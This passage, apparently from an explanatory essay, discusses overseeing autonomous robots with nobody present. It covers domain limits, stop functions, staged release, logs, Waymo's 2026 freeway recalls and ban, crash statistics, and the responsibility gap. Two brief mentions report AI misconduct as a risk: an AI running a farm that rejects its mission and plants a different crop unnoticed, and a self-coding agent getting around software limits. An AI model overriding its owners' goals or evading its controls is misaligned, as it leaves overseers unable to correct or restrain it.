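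Uncertainty therefore offers much less protection when nobody is there. It can still make the robot switch itself off, but only if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. With payoffs of +10 and −20, the robot acts whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that the detour is good. If the hospital wants the robot to be 99 percent sure before passing the resuscitation room, the hospital has to set that threshold beforehand.

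The robot also stops receiving corrections. No one pushes its arm down, turns it back from the wrong ward or gives it an order that could help it infer what people want. If its objective is slightly wrong at the start of the night, the robot will probably repeat the same mistake on every delivery until morning. Staff can correct the objective when they review the night's work, but only if they find the mistake. Mirsky points out that at L5, the level of full autonomy, there are no instructions left to refuse, so a robot could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission. One of Mirsky's examples is an AI system that runs a farm and decides to grow a completely different crop. If no one was supervising the system, the owner might not find out until the new crop was planted.

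## Overseeing a robot when nobody is involved while it works

When nobody is in the control room, people can still decide beforehand what a robot may do and check afterwards what it did. A manager who adds a corridor to the robot's approved list is approving every later trip through it, including trips on nights when staff have lined the corridor with beds, whereas a technician who approves a detour is approving only one trip. The manager can take days to decide and consult other people, but if she is wrong, the robot may repeat the mistake until somebody reviews the records.

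### Limits on where and how the robot works

A limited operating domain keeps a robot out of situations it handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, which led to a recall of about 3,800 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, the cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Waymo had no repair ready, so it limited the cars' operating domain as a stopgap by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps. Every affected car had this update by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

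A domain limit fails when the robot can't tell that it has left the domain. A map can exclude a road that often floods, but it can't account for a flood that nobody has reported. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. An operator can find such failures by comparing the robot's recorded positions with an independent record, such as a list of closed roads.

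Caps on speed and force reduce the harm from mistakes that the other measures don't prevent. The loaded delivery robot has 50 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s. If a bumper that compresses by 5 centimetres absorbs all of it, the average force is 50/0.05, or 1,000 newtons. At half the speed, the force falls to 250 newtons, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. A force cap can make a motorized drawer stop closing when it meets a hand. These caps don't reduce the harm from medicine in the wrong locker, and they protect people less if staff overload the robot or its brakes wear out. A longer stopping distance in a weekly test would reveal either problem.

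A low speed can't prevent every collision. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Her injuries were minor but would probably have been worse at the limit.

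The car's fallback was to stop in its lane, which it did almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the street. A fallback deals with problems the robot recognizes, such as a failed sensor or a blocked route. It fails when stopping creates a new danger, or when many robots stop at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. This failure isn't visible in logs that record only "stopped safely", so they should also include where the robot stopped and for how long.

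An independent stop function halts the robot when its main software doesn't recognize a fault. If no supervisor is there to trigger it, the hospital can have it triggered by a switch in the bumper, a beacon at a forbidden doorway, or a timer that cuts the power if the main software stops sending a regular signal. People outside the organisation may also need a way to stop a fleet. Under rules that California issued in 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to make its vehicles leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and the company has to answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This works only if the company receives the message and its cars respond. Someone has to test a stop function regularly, because it is rarely needed and can be broken for months without anyone noticing.

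### Testing and staged release

Testing before release finds failures in the situations that testers think of, but they could easily miss one, as Waymo's 2025 school bus recall shows. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would start moving again before the bus's signals were off. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this defect.

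Robots also face new situations when they work in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering events they have no script for. If most incidents after release are of kinds the test plan didn't cover, the plan was too narrow, and repeating the same tests won't help.

Releasing robots in stages limits how many people a missed fault can affect, and California has used permits to do this. On 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded Waymo's permitted area in Northern California beyond the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion.

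A small first stage may miss rare faults. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake on one delivery in 10,000. At 12 deliveries a night, one robot would take an average of 833 nights to make that mistake, while 20 robots would take about 42. Staged release therefore fails if a company expands before it has enough experience to learn from. It also fails if the next stage is a different kind of task, such as driving on freeways after city streets. A rise in incidents per mile or per delivery after an expansion is the sign to go back a stage.

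### Logs, incident reports and recalls

Logs let people find repeated faults and reconstruct accidents. But a robot can't record an obstacle or mistake it didn't detect. The hospital can catch these only by comparing the log with another source, such as the ward's record of the medicine it received.

Incident reports add what other people saw. In May 2024, NHTSA cited such reports when it opened an evaluation of Waymo's driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo later recalled software older than its November 2024 release because cars could hit gates and chains. Reporting fails when witnesses don't know whom to tell, or when a near miss seems too minor to mention. One sign of this is that outsiders, such as schools with cameras on their buses, have records of events the company hadn't counted.

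The power to recall or restrict a whole fleet matters more for robots than for most machines, because a software fault is usually in every copy. In its recall report on construction zones, Waymo estimates that 100 percent of the vehicles covered have the defect. A restriction can take effect within hours, and a software repair can reach thousands of cars in days. If the repair doesn't work, every car still has the fault, and the company may not find out until there is another incident.

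### The hospital's night shift

Suppose the hospital wants its delivery robot to make 12 ten-minute deliveries a night with no supervisor. At its daytime rate of one request for every 28 minutes of work, the robot would get stuck 4.3 times a night. The hospital can prevent most of this by letting the robot choose among approved corridors and limiting it to step-free routes with automatic doors, which would eliminate 14 of the 16 requests in a day shift.

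The other two requests, for remote driving, come once every 224 minutes of work. The robot would then get stuck about once every two nights, and about four nights in ten would include at least one failure. Each time, a nurse would have to fetch the medicine. The deliveries the robot completes would be fully autonomous, but the hospital would still need someone who can leave the ward at night.

| Instrument | Rule for the night shift | Sign that it is failing |
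|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Three wards on step-free routes, no morphine, and no route past the resuscitation room | A beacon detects the robot outside its area |
| Speed and force caps | 0.5 m/s near people and 1 m/s elsewhere | The stopping distance grows in the weekly test |
| Fallback | The robot parks by a wall, clear of doors, and alerts the ward | A nurse finds the robot before any alert arrives |
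| Independent stop | The bumper and the emergency button cut the power without using the main software | The robot keeps moving in the weekly test |
| Testing | A technician watches for 30 nights but steps in only to prevent harm | The first week alone brings a new kind of fault |
| Staged release | One ward first, then another after 300 correct deliveries | Errors per delivery rise when a ward joins |
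| Logs | A pharmacist compares them with the ward's medicine records every morning | The records disagree |
| Incident reports | Any nurse can file one in a minute | Nurses complain to each other but file nothing |
| Power to restrict | The night manager can park every robot, and only the facilities manager can restart them | The same fault returns after a restart |

If all 360 deliveries in the 30-night trial reach the right locker, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 0.83 percent, or one wrong delivery every ten nights. That may be acceptable for medicine that a nurse checks before use, but not for morphine, so the hospital doesn't let the robot carry it. The pharmacist's morning check comes too late for urgent doses, so the ward also needs an alert whenever a barcode doesn't match or an expected box doesn't arrive.

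### How California took Waymo's cars off the freeways

Waymo's trouble with construction zones in 2026 tested most of these instruments. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures.

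On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of it. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

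Waymo owned all the cars and sent them new software between 16 and 29 June. The software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to any car that entered a zone, so the remedy relied partly on people. NHTSA says the cars first returned to freeways on 25 June. Passengers got freeway rides back gradually from late July, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

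The problem continued after the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

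California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order covered both of the company's permits, for public service and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo by then had also stopped, or was stopping, freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places where it offered them.

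Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it has gone back to having a supervisor in the car on those roads. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported on 21 November that Waymo had issued two more recalls. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November, Waymo had no final repair for the freeway-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV had given no date for lifting its order.

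It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. The recall report lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Rivers reports 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison needs the number of closures the cars encountered in each period.

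### What the regulator could and could not control

The DMV could decide where in California Waymo drove without a person in the car, and what the company had to prove before returning to freeways. It used this power narrowly, letting Waymo keep its service on surface streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

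The DMV had no authority outside California, so Waymo itself decided to pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas. The agency also couldn't repair the software, and it acted only after cars had driven into places where people were working. Three of the incidents happened four days after the Burlingame closure and two days before the order took effect. In May, by contrast, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day.

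NHTSA has national authority over vehicle defects, but in the June recall Waymo investigated the fault, designed the remedy and chose when to resume. Federal rules required the company to describe its remedy, but a description doesn't show that the remedy works. The DMV now requires Waymo to show, before its next release, that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Otherwise, the regulator would have to show that they can't after another incident.

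EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is also adding controls after robotaxis blocked first responders, and will require licences and emergency response plans.

### Whether driverless cars crash less

Waymo says that the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. It reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. According to Nusca, they had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

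Waymo calculated these figures itself, using an approach that its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) described in a journal article on the first 56.7 million miles. They compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. The choice of benchmark matters because the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addressed part of this problem using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims even when compared with recent car models. This study had an outside partner but was not independent of Waymo.

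The evidence on deaths is much weaker, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman has long pointed out. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo's total mileage is just short of that, and its cars have already been in fatal crashes. In one, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A few crashes can't establish a reliable death rate, particularly when other drivers caused them.

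Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the public will expect driverless cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. He also objected to how companies present these cars, because humans can be involved even when the driver's seat is empty. For example, Waymo's "fully autonomous" miles include trips on which remote staff gave advice, so its crash rates reflect the performance of the cars and the staff together.

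The figures are strong evidence against the claim that a car must become less safe when nobody is driving it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of removing a supervisor, because they compare Waymo's cars with ordinary cars driven by people, not with the same Waymo cars watched by a trained person. That person would probably have kept some of the cars out of closed lanes, since an attentive driver can easily recognize cones. On a quiet street the benefit might be small, and supervisors also make mistakes, as the school bus incident in Austin showed. The value of a supervisor therefore has to be measured for each kind of road or task, and crash totals for the whole fleet are too coarse for that.

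### Who is responsible when nobody was in control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But if a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, its makers and operators may be unable to do either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

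Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army about the risk or couldn't have predicted the weapon's choice, or to blame the commander, whose orders didn't determine the target. Blaming the weapon is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow believes that war can be just only if someone can answer for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

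Several philosophers reply that people can still be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This removes much of the unfairness, since the person can refuse, but it doesn't make the machine easier to control. Nyholm (2018) compares the machine and the people in charge of it to a subordinate and a superior. People set a self-driving car's goals, monitor how it performs and update it, so the people in charge of that process are responsible for what it does.

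Nyholm's reply fits Waymo well. The company develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, and its recall report gives the dates when its committees restricted freeway driving and decided on a recall. Matthias's argument is strongest for the first car that drove into a construction zone, if nobody could have foreseen it. By November, Waymo had known about the problem for seven months and had chosen to put the cars back on freeways. Someone can be responsible for that choice without having predicted exactly which car would fail, or where.

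Legal liability is easier to assign than blame. California's new rules let police cite Waymo for a traffic violation by one of its driverless cars, so the state can penalize the company without finding an individual who made a mistake. Liability is harder to assign for the hospital's robot because one company built it and another organisation runs it. Before the first night shift, the two need to agree in writing who approves each limit, who investigates each incident and who pays if a patient is harmed.

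### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give up control to a system. The paper is mainly about software agents. Its levels of autonomy run from programs in which an AI model has no influence over what happens next, through models that choose which tools to use, to agents that write and run new code beyond the limits their developers set. It finds that greater autonomy tends to increase the risks across values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. For example, an agent that can reach more of a person's accounts can leak more of their data, and an early mistake can spread through every later step.

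Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend systems that keep some human control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found the error before anyone retaliated.

One objection is that human control often works badly. The people in 1980 had independent information and enough time to check it, but a technician watching a moving robot may have neither. Involving her could create a false sense of safety and delay or distort decisions the machine would have made well.

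"Full autonomy" can mean that a system works without help or that it can do things nobody planned for. Mitchell and colleagues are most worried about the second. The night robot works without help, but it can only carry certain medicines along certain corridors, at a speed people chose. It may well be less dangerous than a supervised agent with access to every drug cabinet and patient record. This distinction suggests that people should first limit what a system can do and how much irreversible harm it can cause, then decide whether involving a person would reduce the remaining risk.

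This answer works only if the limits hold. The hospital can enforce many of them with locked doors and a separate power switch, which the robot's software can't change. A software agent that writes its own code might find a way around limits that are also software, so Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much stronger for such an agent. Waymo's cars fell between these cases. They couldn't rewrite their limits, but a row of cones held them back only when their software recognized it.
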